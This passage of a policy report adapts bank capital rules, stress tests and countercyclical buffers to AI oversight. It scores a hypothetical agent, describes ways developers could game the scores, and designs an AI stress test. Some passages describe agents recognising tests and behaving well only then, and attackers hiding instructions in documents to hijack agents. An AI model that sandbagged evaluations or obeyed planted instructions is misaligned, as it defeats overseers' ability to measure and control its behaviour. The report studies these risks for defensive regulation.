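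Mehta applies the measures to a hypothetical "Model X", which about 400 researchers at a systemically important developer use as an agent. The developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, higher than its user count alone would justify, because it can write to a system that feeds code into the company's products.

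Multiplying the three values gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper ends of these ranges, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the uncertainty puts Model X in that tier, though a developer that discloses more can get a lower score.

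Judging by Mehta's numbers, uncertainty about reach matters more than the vague disclosure of the agent's tools, which he mostly blames. The cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the line, if autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70, but it would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the line, if reach were known to be exactly 0.15.

Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
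| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X needs 412 more. The institute could supply them in 412 hours with full access to the model's internals, but would need 1,030 hours with its present access. The formula therefore gives the developer a reason to allow outsiders fuller access to its model.

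Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Because all three of the model's results are unfavourable, the developer has to isolate it from most of the network and suspend its access to the system that feeds the company's products until an independent audit. The developer may not add users or tools, and must arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the model's tier.

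### What the buffer is made of, and how to game it

In Mehta's scheme, the safety buffer is this set of restrictions and checks, plus the time and money they take. It grows with risk, as bank capital does, but much less exactly. A bank score of 300 translates into a surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, but Mehta does not say how much isolation or auditing a given ECAR requires.

He calls gaming the most important way the scheme could fail, and cites banks that calculated their own risk weights. These banks chose favourable assumptions, so the Basel Committee set a floor. A bank's own models cannot bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

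For AI, Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would reach the same figures. Developers would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the scores and penalise false reports. He also argues that a developer could not avoid the buffer by skipping tests, since few red-team hours or a low robustness score would enlarge it.

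Those safeguards would not stop every trick:

- **Testing in-house.** A developer's own team earns 0.3 weighted hours for each hour of work, so it can reach the minimum of 1,000 with about 3,300 hours. Twenty people could do that in a month, with no outside tester involved. A separate minimum for independent hours would close this gap.
- **Splitting a deployment.** Two separate copies of Model X, each with half the reach, would score about 3.2 × 10²⁵ each and avoid the strictest tier, though together they could do just as much damage. The tier for institutions would catch this only if it added up all of a developer's deployments.
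- **Performing for the test.** A model that recognises the standard evaluation and behaves well during it would get a high robustness score.

Hours are also an odd unit once AI systems do much of the testing, because an automated tester can try thousands of attacks in the time a person needs for a few. Mehta recommends discounting hours that repeat earlier work, which would help, but counting the kinds of attack tried would be more direct.

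The measures of autonomy and reach have the same weakness as a bank's share of the worldwide total. If a competitor builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR halves, though the model has not changed. Mehta counts this moving scale as an advantage. It makes some sense for banks, since a larger economy can better absorb a given loss. But an agent that can delete a hospital's records does not become less dangerous when someone builds a more autonomous one. A fixed scale would be safer, with new levels added at the top as models improve.

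Like the G-SIB score, the three measures do not account for similarity between developers. Two developers whose models share a flaw get the same scores as two whose models do not. Mehta leaves common exposures to a separate reporting system, in which a government coordinator would look for the same problem at several developers.

### Why the buffer is not capital

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that AI has no equivalent of capital at all. Capital works because of three properties of money.

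The first is a common unit. A bank's losses on mortgages, shares and fraud are all measured in dollars, so one reserve can cover their sum. But a single session with an AI agent may leak a password, send a payment to the wrong person and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert these harms into one unit, and think that choosing a conversion rate only hides a value judgement inside a number.

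A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss, wherever the loss comes from. AI safeguards are not interchangeable in this way. Payment limits and payment reviews, for example, don't address a leaked password. The value of one safeguard also depends on the others. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 wrong payments a year, each as large as its payment limit allows. With a limit of $1,000, raising the share that reviewers catch from 50% to 90% saves $400,000 a year. With a limit of $200, the same improvement saves only $80,000.

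Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. If the operator in the example will accept losses of $100,000 a year, it can have either reviewers who catch 90% of wrong payments and a limit of $1,000, or reviewers who catch 50% and a limit of $200. It would also have to meet separate standards for leaks and other harms, and better payment review could not make up for failing them.

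The third property is that money can replace lost money. But as Nagaraj and Lee argue in their case for prevention, no reserve can bring back stolen data or a destroyed database.

Mehta accepts that some differences between banks and AI developers weaken the comparison. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who checks the assets and debts also knows the capital. An autonomy score of 0.70 can't be checked this way, because no such identity links it to anything in a developer's accounts. Banks also have lenders who charge more, or leave, when they think a bank has become riskier. Nothing similar continuously prices the risk that a developer poses to others, since its share price would mostly reflect the risk to its investors. Finally, AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while lending booms last for years, so AI supervisors have less time to form a judgement.

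### Insurance, bonds and liability

Some AI harms are financial losses, which ordinary financial tools could cover. Courts and insurers also regularly put a price on injuries and leaked records, so the lack of a common unit is less complete than Nagaraj and Lee suggest.

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. But if a developer with $5 billion causes $50 billion of damage, it can pay only a tenth, and a larger disaster would cost it nothing extra. To help cover the unpaid damage, a regulator could require the developer to deposit a bond before using a model. Victims could claim this money even if the developer went bankrupt. The regulator could require a larger bond for a model with wider reach.

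Insurance spreads losses among many customers, which works badly when they all depend on the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of an AI fault. If the faults are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all the hospitals use one model and fail together, the insurer will usually have no claims, but one year in a hundred it will owe $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer would need fifty times as much money on hand, so it would probably exclude such events or cap what it pays.

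Premiums could still supply part of the price signal that Mehta finds missing. An insurer that charged more for agents with wide permissions would push operators to limit those permissions. But it would have few past losses on which to base its premiums, and no reason to count harm that its policies did not cover.

Even full compensation would not do everything capital does. A bank with enough capital can take a loss and keep lending, which is what macroprudential regulators most want. If a hospital relies on an AI model to read its scans and the model fails, a payout does not get the scans read.

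### Requirements that grow with reach

These objections weaken the case for capital more than the principle behind the surcharge. A regulator can require more of a system whose failure would do more harm, whatever form the requirement takes. Nagaraj and Lee themselves would have firms rank their agents by autonomy, reach and the reversibility of their actions, and set the required containment accordingly. Mehta's ECAR omits reversibility, which is a mistake if no reserve can cover irreversible harm.

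Suppose one diagnostic model serves 100 hospitals and another serves 400, and a failure does the same damage at each hospital. For the expected damage to be equal, the second model should fail a quarter as often, for example in 0.25% of cases instead of 1%. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the models meet these rates would therefore take about 300 tests without a failure for the first and about 1,200 for the second.

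This calculation works only if the tests are realistic and the faults are ordinary, since an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Meeting a standard of one failure in a million would also take 3 million tests without a failure.

Limits on what an agent can do are closer to capital, because they contain losses even from causes that nobody foresaw. A $200 payment limit caps the loss from each payment whether the agent was attacked, misread an invoice or had a flaw in its training. The limit has to be enforced outside the agent, so that a compromised agent cannot change it.

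Reach is also a rough guide to harm. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 scans a day, doctors could take over all the work of the two smaller models, so only the failure of the largest would leave scans unread. Extra requirements should therefore start at a threshold, as the bank surcharge does at 130 points, and depend on whether users have a tested fallback. A threshold would also spare small developers most of the cost.

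### Would the numbers give false confidence?

Mehta raises an objection to his own scheme. His measures are estimates built on other estimates, they may change too fast for supervisors to follow, and the agency he has in mind to run the scheme shows little interest in enforcement. Ratios and tiers could then look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking, and people might trust a model because of its good score.

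He replies that he borrows the function of the bank rules, not their form. He would calibrate the three measures in pilot exercises and reject them if they fail. He also points out that risk-weighted assets are rough estimates that have proved useful. The surcharge supports this point, since two official methods give average surcharges of 2.7% and 1.4% for the same American banks.

A wrong score does less harm in banking than in AI, because a bank's extra capital still absorbs losses, whereas a wrong autonomy score may leave a model without the one safeguard it needed. That is a good reason to use autonomy scores at first only to add scrutiny, and never to relax a restriction.

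The planned exercises would also need to test whether ECAR predicts damage. As planned, they would simulate incidents such as the theft of a model and measure how quickly people respond and how long an intruder goes unnoticed, which shows only whether the response works. To test ECAR, assessors could score a set of deployments in advance, with two teams scoring each one separately. Attackers who did not know the scores would then try to take over each agent in a copy of its real environment and do as much damage as they could. If the two teams disagreed widely, or if the agents with high scores did no more damage than the others, ECAR would not be fit for setting requirements.

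## Stress tests of the whole system

Scores and surcharges are based on a bank's current condition, while regulators use stress tests to estimate whether it would have enough capital to get through a much worse year. The same method could show what would happen if a widely used AI model failed, but most bank stress tests leave out the reactions that make such a failure spread.

### How a stress test works

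*Stress Testing Banks* (Bernanke, 2013) describes how the Federal Reserve runs its stress tests. Its economists write a scenario, usually a severe recession. Supervisors estimate what each bank would lose and earn in that scenario, work out how much capital it would have left, and compare the result with a benchmark.

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario, it loses 8% of its $40 billion of mortgages, 20% of its $10 billion of credit card debt and 7% of its $50 billion of business loans, a total of $8.7 billion. It earns $4.7 billion over the same period, so its capital falls by $4 billion and its ratio drops to 8%.

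In the United States, this drop of four percentage points sets the bank's "stress capital buffer", which replaces the standard 2.5% buffer when the drop is larger. Regulators also add a year of planned dividends, which this example ignores. The bank needs 4.5% plus 4%, or 8.5%, before any surcharge for its size. It has 12%, so it can keep paying dividends.

### The 2009 test

American regulators first tested the largest banks together in early 2009, when investors had stopped trusting the banks' own figures. The 19 banks they tested held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, and all of them exceeded the minimum capital ratios.

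*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes how supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18–20% over two years for credit cards. A bank could use other rates if it had evidence for them, and supervisors then adjusted its estimates. In the scenario, the banks would lose 9.1% of their loans overall, more than American banks lost in the worst two years of the 1930s.

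| Results for the 19 banks | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Common equity at the end of 2008 | 412.5 |
| Losses in 2009 and 2010 | 599.2 |
| Revenue available to absorb losses | 362.9 |
| Extra common equity needed, based on the end of 2008 | 185.0 |
| Amount covered by early May 2009 | 110.4 |
| Amount still needed | 74.6 |

Ten of the 19 banks fell short. Nearly all had enough Tier 1 capital in total, but too little of it was common equity, which absorbs losses first. The ten had a month to write a plan and until November to carry it out. The Treasury would supply any money that private investors did not.

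Regulators normally keep such findings secret, and some observers warned that publishing them would backfire. A year later, the Federal Reserve (2010) credited publication with much of the test's success, because outside analysts could check the numbers. Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, called the test one of the "critical turning points" of the crisis.

That is the central bank's assessment of its own work, and the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and putting capital into banks at the time. The promise of Treasury money probably mattered a lot, because news that ten large banks were short of capital would have been far more alarming without it. An AI regulator that disclosed a serious weakness in a model would also need a remedy ready.

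### Many banks, but not yet the system

Testing every bank against the same scenario reveals some common exposures. If all the banks have made similar risky mortgages, they all lose money when house prices fall. Bernanke therefore considered the tests partly macroprudential.

But the scenario fixes those house prices in advance, so the banks' responses can't change them. In the earlier example of forced sales, ten banks each started with capital of 5 and lost 1. A standard stress test would put each bank's remaining capital at 4, but after three rounds of sales each had about 0.5.

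The Bank of England (2024) tried to include such reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses. In the scenario, which lasted ten business days, geopolitical tensions pushed up borrowing costs for governments and companies, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted.

In the first round, the firms described what they would do and what they expected of each other. For instance, funds estimated each day's losses and explained how they would raise cash, and banks said how much they would lend. The central bank then added up the plans and compared them.

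For the second round, it changed the scenario to reflect the firms' combined actions. Corporate borrowing costs rose further and repo loans became harder to get. Firms also learned where they had misjudged each other and could revise their plans.

The shock led to about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a position loses value. Most investors could meet them at first, mainly by pledging securities. Many then expected to borrow more through repo, but the banks did not intend to meet all of this demand, even though they had the capacity. Pension schemes and others also planned to sell corporate bonds much faster than anyone planned to buy them.

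The government bond market withstood the stress, partly because funds had built up larger reserves after a crisis in 2022. Regulators do not require all of these reserves, so funds could reduce them.

Examining firms one at a time would not have revealed the problem with repo, because a fund's plan to borrow from its bank and the bank's plan to lend less could each look reasonable on its own.

The exact figures are less reliable than the findings about behaviour because they depend on what firms said they would do and on the positions they held on October 31, 2023. On that day, hedge funds were net lenders in the repo market for British government bonds. By late 2024 they were large net borrowers, so the same shock could have had quite different effects.

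### Asking firms or using a model

A central bank can also simulate the whole system with its own model. This is quicker and can be repeated often, but a model in which every fund behaves typically may miss the few that panic. The Banque de France and the Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7, recommends combining the two approaches. A French exercise that began in October 2025 does this by using a model to calibrate the scenario and represent the firms that did not take part.

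According to the report, firms responded to the first British exercise by revising their assumptions about how others would behave, and some brought together departments that had planned separately. The Bank of England used the results to support possible reforms of the repo market.

A second British exercise covers private markets, where funds lend to companies or buy them outright. According to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), 46 firms are working through a five-year recession in which UK output falls by 4%, interest rates reach 7% and share prices fall by 35%. The firms can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. The final report is due in 2027.

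Participation in the Bank of England's stress test of private markets is voluntary, because the Bank does not regulate private equity funds and cannot compel them to join (PE Insights, *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*). An AI stress test would have the same problem if a major developer declined to take part, because nobody else could say how much spare capacity that developer had or when it would suspend its model.

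### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing scenario

A stress test can also miss a weakness because nobody thought of the right scenario. Reverse stress testing partly addresses this by starting with a failure and working backwards to the events that could cause it.

The bank at the start of this report has $60 of business loans, $40 of government bonds and $5 of capital. It would lose all its capital if the loans lost 8.3% of their value, which could happen in a recession, or if the bonds lost 12.5%. If the bonds lose about 6% for every percentage point that interest rates rise, a rise of about two points would cause that loss. A stress test based on a recession would probably miss this danger, because interest rates usually fall in a recession, which raises the value of bonds.

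Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its large holdings of long-term bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Except in 2013 and 2015, the Federal Reserve's stress-test scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling short-term rates, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023).

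Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly and was not due for its first supervisory stress test until 2024, so a better scenario would not have caught its problems directly. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure say that the bank failed its internal tests of access to cash and had no workable plan for getting more. So regulators had tested too narrow a range of scenarios, and the bank's managers had not acted on an accurate warning from their own tests.

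In *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (2023), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for adding several exploratory scenarios to bank stress tests. Banking Dive reports that he thought large banks face too many different risks for one scenario to capture.

Reverse testing would help find such scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are, so somebody still has to decide which of the many possible failures deserve attention.

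### Should banks see the test in advance?

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to change its annual stress test. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028. According to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a Chinese news report on the vote, the Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing the overall level.

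Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. Each year, the average moves by half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out. If a bank's results vary randomly around a steady level, averaging halves the typical yearly change.

However, averaging delays the response if the bank has really become riskier. If the projected fall in its capital ratio rises from 3 to 5 percentage points and stays there, its buffer would be 4% in the first year and 5% in the second. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor who voted for the original proposal, shared this concern about outdated information.

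Banks had long complained that the models were a "black box", and their trade groups sued in December 2024. Their case is reasonable, because a mistake in a model can force a bank to hold billions of dollars in extra capital, and outsiders may find mistakes that the central bank missed. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that public scrutiny would improve the rules and strengthen trust in them.

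The case against publishing the models is that banks will prepare for the test instead of for a crisis. Suppose mortgages and loans to data centres are equally risky, but the published models project losses of 8% on mortgages and 3% on data centre loans. A bank could move $10 billion from mortgages to data centre loans and cut its projected losses by $500 million without becoming any safer. If many banks did this, they would also share a new exposure to data centres.

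In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), a governor adds that restricting the scenarios would make it harder to probe unusual risks, and that banks would invest less in their own risk management. Bernanke warned in 2013 that banks might simply adopt the supervisors' models, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank has the same blind spots.

The comment process can also slow the test down. In early 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed leaving the banks' buffers unchanged instead of updating them with that year's results. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), saying he had opposed the comment process because it would make the tests stagnate. He also cast the only vote against the September reforms.

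Regulators succeeded in 2009 by publishing the test results, when it was too late for banks to change their loans to suit the test. That success therefore does not settle the dispute over publishing the models beforehand. Doing so has benefits, but the more precisely banks know the scenario, the less the test shows about their ability to handle a surprise.

Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr suggested no longer basing capital requirements directly on stress test results. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, and supervisors could try stranger scenarios. This approach also suits AI better, because nobody can yet turn the results of an AI exercise into a precise requirement.

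### A stress test for AI systems

An AI version of the British exercise could include three developers, twenty of their largest customers and the cloud companies they share. In the scenario, attackers hide instructions in ordinary documents, and agents running on model A begin taking actions that nobody requested. A few hours later, A's developer suspends the model.

In round one, each participant writes down what it would do hour by hour and what help it expects from the others. The organisers then add up the plans. In the earlier hospital example, suspending model A left 20,000 scans a day unread, because doctors could read only 30,000 and model B, every hospital's fallback, had room for only 10,000 more. The organisers would notice this shortfall as soon as they compared the hospitals' plans with B's capacity.

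Before round two, the organisers tell everyone that B is overloaded. Hospitals that already use B might reserve extra capacity as a precaution, much as firms in the British exercise cut their risks before they had to. If these hospitals take 6,000 of the 10,000 extra scans that B can read, the number left unread rises to 26,000. If the same attack also works on B and its developer suspends it too, neither model can read the 85,000 scans that the two normally read each day. Model C has no spare capacity and doctors still read 30,000, so 55,000 go unread.

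The second round could also reveal ways to limit the damage. For instance, the hospitals could agree to postpone routine scans and give urgent ones priority on B.

The organisers could measure five things:

| Output | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Critical work left undone | Scans, payments or other tasks per hour that no model, older software or person can take over |
| Lack of fallback capacity | Work that customers plan to send to a fallback, minus what it can accept |
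| Detection time | Hours until the first participant notices the fault, and until all of them know |
| Irreversible actions | Number that agents complete before somebody stops them |
| Mismatched expectations | Plans that rely on help another participant does not intend to give |

They could then run a reverse test, in which they start with a failure, such as 20,000 unread scans in a day, and look for the smallest set of faults that would cause it. Losing model A would be enough, but losing model B would not, because doctors could read all 25,000 of its scans.

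### Existing exercises and the FSB's warning

Some existing exercises include parts of this design. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to rehearse their response to an AI security incident. Such a discussion can show who would call whom, but it does not measure the total demand for a fallback model.

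Also in 2024, the European Central Bank tested how well banks could respond to and recover from a cyberattack, as Feldberg (2024) told Congress. That is closer to what an AI exercise needs than a projection of loan losses. Mehta's proposed pilots, which would simulate incidents such as the theft of a model, could show how developers would respond. The British exercise offers the best method for combining all the participants' reactions.

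Financial authorities have started to call for preparation on this scale. In August, Financial Stability Board (FSB) chair and Bank of England governor Bailey (2026) wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, financial firms should prepare for simultaneous failures at several firms or in technology they share.

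The letter's other priorities include fixing software flaws faster and being able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", or empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). A bank can practise both alone, but if fifty banks had to rebuild in the same week, they might all need the same cloud companies and few specialists. Only a joint exercise would show whether those suppliers could help every bank at once.

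Shared suppliers have already caused smaller disruptions of this kind. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which affected services in many countries. It also cites a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments and cash withdrawals at Revolut, as well as services at several other financial firms.

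In October 2026, Bailey sent the G20 a second letter along with the FSB's final recommendations on how financial firms should adopt AI. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that safe adoption will remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027. Such guidance is useful, but firms could all follow it and still choose the same fallback.

### No table of loss rates

The 2009 test worked partly because supervisors could use decades of data on loan losses, including figures from the 1930s, to estimate how many borrowers would default in a severe recession. AI regulators have no similar data on, for example, what share of agents would obey a hidden instruction or how much damage each would do. Nagaraj and Lee say the central problem they leave unsolved is fitting their models to data from working systems.

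An AI exercise should therefore measure hours, unread scans and missing capacity before anyone tries to convert the results into a dollar loss. It also should not give developers a pass or fail grade. The British exercise gave the participating firms no such grade and still found gaps in their plans.

### Attackers who respond to the test

A recession does not get worse because banks have prepared for a different one. Attackers can look for whatever the defenders left out.

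Attackers also have more reason to target a popular model. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $20 from each agent it compromises. It would lose money against 10,000 agents but could earn $20 million from a million agents. Nagaraj and Lee show that a larger fleet can face a higher risk of a system-wide loss when the cost of an attack is fixed and the payoff grows with the fleet. In their model, better detection can also push attackers towards irreversible actions, where catching them afterwards does not help.

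The organisers should include a team of attackers who can change their plan between rounds, because a fixed scenario would miss both effects. If everyone moves from A to B in round one, the team can attack B in round two.

Publishing stress test results is also riskier when attackers can adapt to them. In 2009, information about a bank's losses let lenders decide whether it was safe to lend again, but revealing that most hospitals rely on the same fallback would show attackers what to target next. Organisers should publish totals and general findings, but give the details only to participants who can fix the weaknesses.

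### Models that recognise the test

Bankers may change their behaviour to suit a stress test, but the test doesn't make their borrowers, such as a homeowner who has lost her job, any more likely to repay. Unlike those borrowers, an AI model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 2% of ordinary sessions but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see harmful actions in only 0.2% of test sessions, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not bring it closer to 2%. Adding agents to the test would not help either if they all run on the same model, because they would probably notice the same signs that they were being tested.

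The first part of an AI exercise largely avoids this problem, since people at each company write the plans. They may still depart from them in a real emergency, as bankers may. But an exercise that relies only on people's plans cannot show what the AI agents would do.

To find out, organisers would have to run the agents in copies of their working environments, using realistic documents and ordinary tasks alongside the attack. They could then compare the agents' behaviour on the ordinary tasks with logs from real use. A large difference would suggest that the agents had noticed they were being tested, but a close match would not prove that they hadn't.

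The most severe scenarios are the hardest to make realistic. A copied hospital system can include thousands of believable patient records, but a simulated national emergency also needs news reports, messages from other hospitals and delays at suppliers. One implausible detail could reveal the test to every agent running on the same model. Organisers should therefore not use good behaviour in such a test to justify giving the agents wider permissions.

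## Requirements that tighten during a boom

Banks find it hard to raise capital once a downturn has begun. The countercyclical capital buffer is a requirement that regulators increase during a lending boom, when profits are high and investors will still buy bank shares, and reduce in a downturn.

### Why danger grows while losses are low

Suppose a family has an $80,000 mortgage on a house worth $100,000. House prices rise by 25%, so the house is now worth $125,000 and the loan falls from 80% of its value to 64%. The family now looks like a safer borrower, and the bank lends it another $20,000, which takes the loan back to 80%. If house prices then fall back to their original level, the family owes as much as the house is worth, and the bank has lost its safety margin.

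The bank never broke its own 80% limit. Few borrowers default while prices are rising, because a family in difficulty can sell the house or borrow more against it. If many banks lend this way, the new loans push prices up.

### The Basel guide

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) compares a country's ratio of private credit to GDP with the ratio's long-run trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit gap. A gap below 2 calls for no buffer, and a gap of 10 or more calls for the full 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between, the guide is a straight line:

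buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. The bank at the start of this report has $60 of risk-weighted assets and $5 of capital. This buffer would raise its requirement from 7% to 8.25%, or $4.95, which its capital would just cover. The full buffer of 2.5% would raise the requirement to $5.70, so the bank would need another 70 cents of capital.

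The buffer rate depends on where a bank's borrowers are, not where the bank is based. A bank with half its lending in a country with a 2% buffer and half in a country with none has a buffer of 1%. This makes it harder for foreign banks to undercut local ones during a boom. Regulators can also aim a buffer at one type of lending, such as home loans, as the BIS explains in its current rules.

National authorities may depart from the guide, under a principle called "guided discretion". They need this discretion because the formula can produce perverse results. If GDP falls by 5% and credit stays the same, a credit-to-GDP ratio of 150% rises to about 158%. With the trend still near 150%, the buffer under the guide would be more than 1.8% during a recession.

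Authorities often use this freedom. In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund found that European authorities do not follow the Basel guidance when they set their buffers. The Bank of England, for instance, raised its buffer to 1% while the British credit gap was well below zero.

Authorities have also been slow to act. Until February 2019, every euro area country except Slovakia and Lithuania had a buffer of zero, according to the ECB. Increases normally take effect four quarters after they are announced, to give banks time to raise the capital. *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, from Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, favours starting early because of this delay and because data on risks arrive late. A gradual approach is possible because financial cycles last 15 to 20 years.

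### The release in 2020

The pandemic was the first big test of these buffers. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. It estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero. The United States had nothing to release, because it had never raised its buffer above zero.

Governments guaranteed many business loans at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much lending the release produced. Better evidence shows that releasing a buffer works differently from merely allowing banks to use it. *Caution: do not cross!* (Couaillier et al., 2022) found that euro area banks with little capital above their remaining buffers cut lending more than other banks, even though the rules allowed them to use those buffers.

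Several authorities have since decided to keep a positive buffer in ordinary times, so that they can release it even if they fail to spot a boom.

### How much these tools slow credit

Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) studied 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 in *The use and effectiveness of macroprudential policies*. Countries that used more macroprudential tools had slower credit growth, especially in lending to households. The effect was weaker in rich, open financial systems and during busts. Borrowing from abroad also rose, which suggests that some borrowers avoided the rules.

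Limits on borrowers have some of the largest measured effects. Kuttner and Shim (2013), in *Can non-interest rate policies stabilise housing markets?*, used data from 57 economies and found that growth in housing credit slowed by about 4 to 7 percentage points in the year after authorities tightened the limit on debt payments as a share of income. Such studies may understate the effects because authorities tend to tighten when credit is already growing fast.

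The best evidence on buffers comes from Spain, which from 2000 made banks set aside extra provisions in good times. *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) compared loans to the same firms from banks with different buffers. An extra percentage point of buffer meant about 9 percentage points more credit to firms in bad times, and 6 points more employment at those firms. Spain still had an enormous property boom, followed by a banking crisis.

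Buffers seem better at limiting the damage from a bust than at stopping a boom. This limits their use as a model for AI, where most proposals for countercyclical rules are meant to slow the boom.

### An index of capability surges

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index as an AI counterpart to banking's credit gap. Its main input is the recent growth in ECAR (his estimate of how much damage a model could do), summed across the systemically important developers. Two faster inputs are whether models have crossed danger thresholds announced in advance and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents.

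Developers would face stricter testing, isolation and audit when the index rises, and the requirements would relax when progress slows. As in banking, officials could depart from the index but would have to explain why in public. Mehta accepts that the index cannot distinguish a real acceleration from companies racing or copying each other's ideas, but replies that the credit gap cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy financial development either.

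He does not say how much the rules should tighten for a given reading. Suppose a regulator copied Basel's linear scale, leaving testing requirements unchanged if total ECAR grew by less than 20% in a quarter, doubling them if it grew by 100%, and raising them linearly in between. Growth of 60% would then require 50% more testing, which would raise the minimum for Model X, the hypothetical agent in Mehta's earlier example, from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,500.

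Mehta uses trailing measures, which look back over a period, because they are harder to game than a fixed line. A developer can stop just short of a line or time a release around it, but it gains little by looking good on one day if the rule uses a quarterly average. However, trailing measures respond slowly to sudden changes. If a capability score stays at 100 for two months and jumps to 160 in the third, the quarterly average is only 120. He therefore adds triggers that tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold, whatever the average.

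The index has a more serious fault. ECAR measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so an advance by the leader lowers its competitors' scores. Suppose three developers have equal computing power and reach, and autonomy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 2.6. If the leader then builds an agent twice as autonomous, it still scores 1, but its competitors now score 0.4 each and the total falls to 1.8. The main part of the index would drop by 31% during the kind of surge it is supposed to detect. The tests of AI agents might still catch the surge, but the drop is another reason to prefer a fixed scale.

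### Limits on the pace of progress

Other proposals would limit the pace of AI progress directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier* that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. By early December, there were at least some concrete proposals for pacing.

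The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, and think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The text could change, since the sponsors were still seeking comments when they released an outline (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

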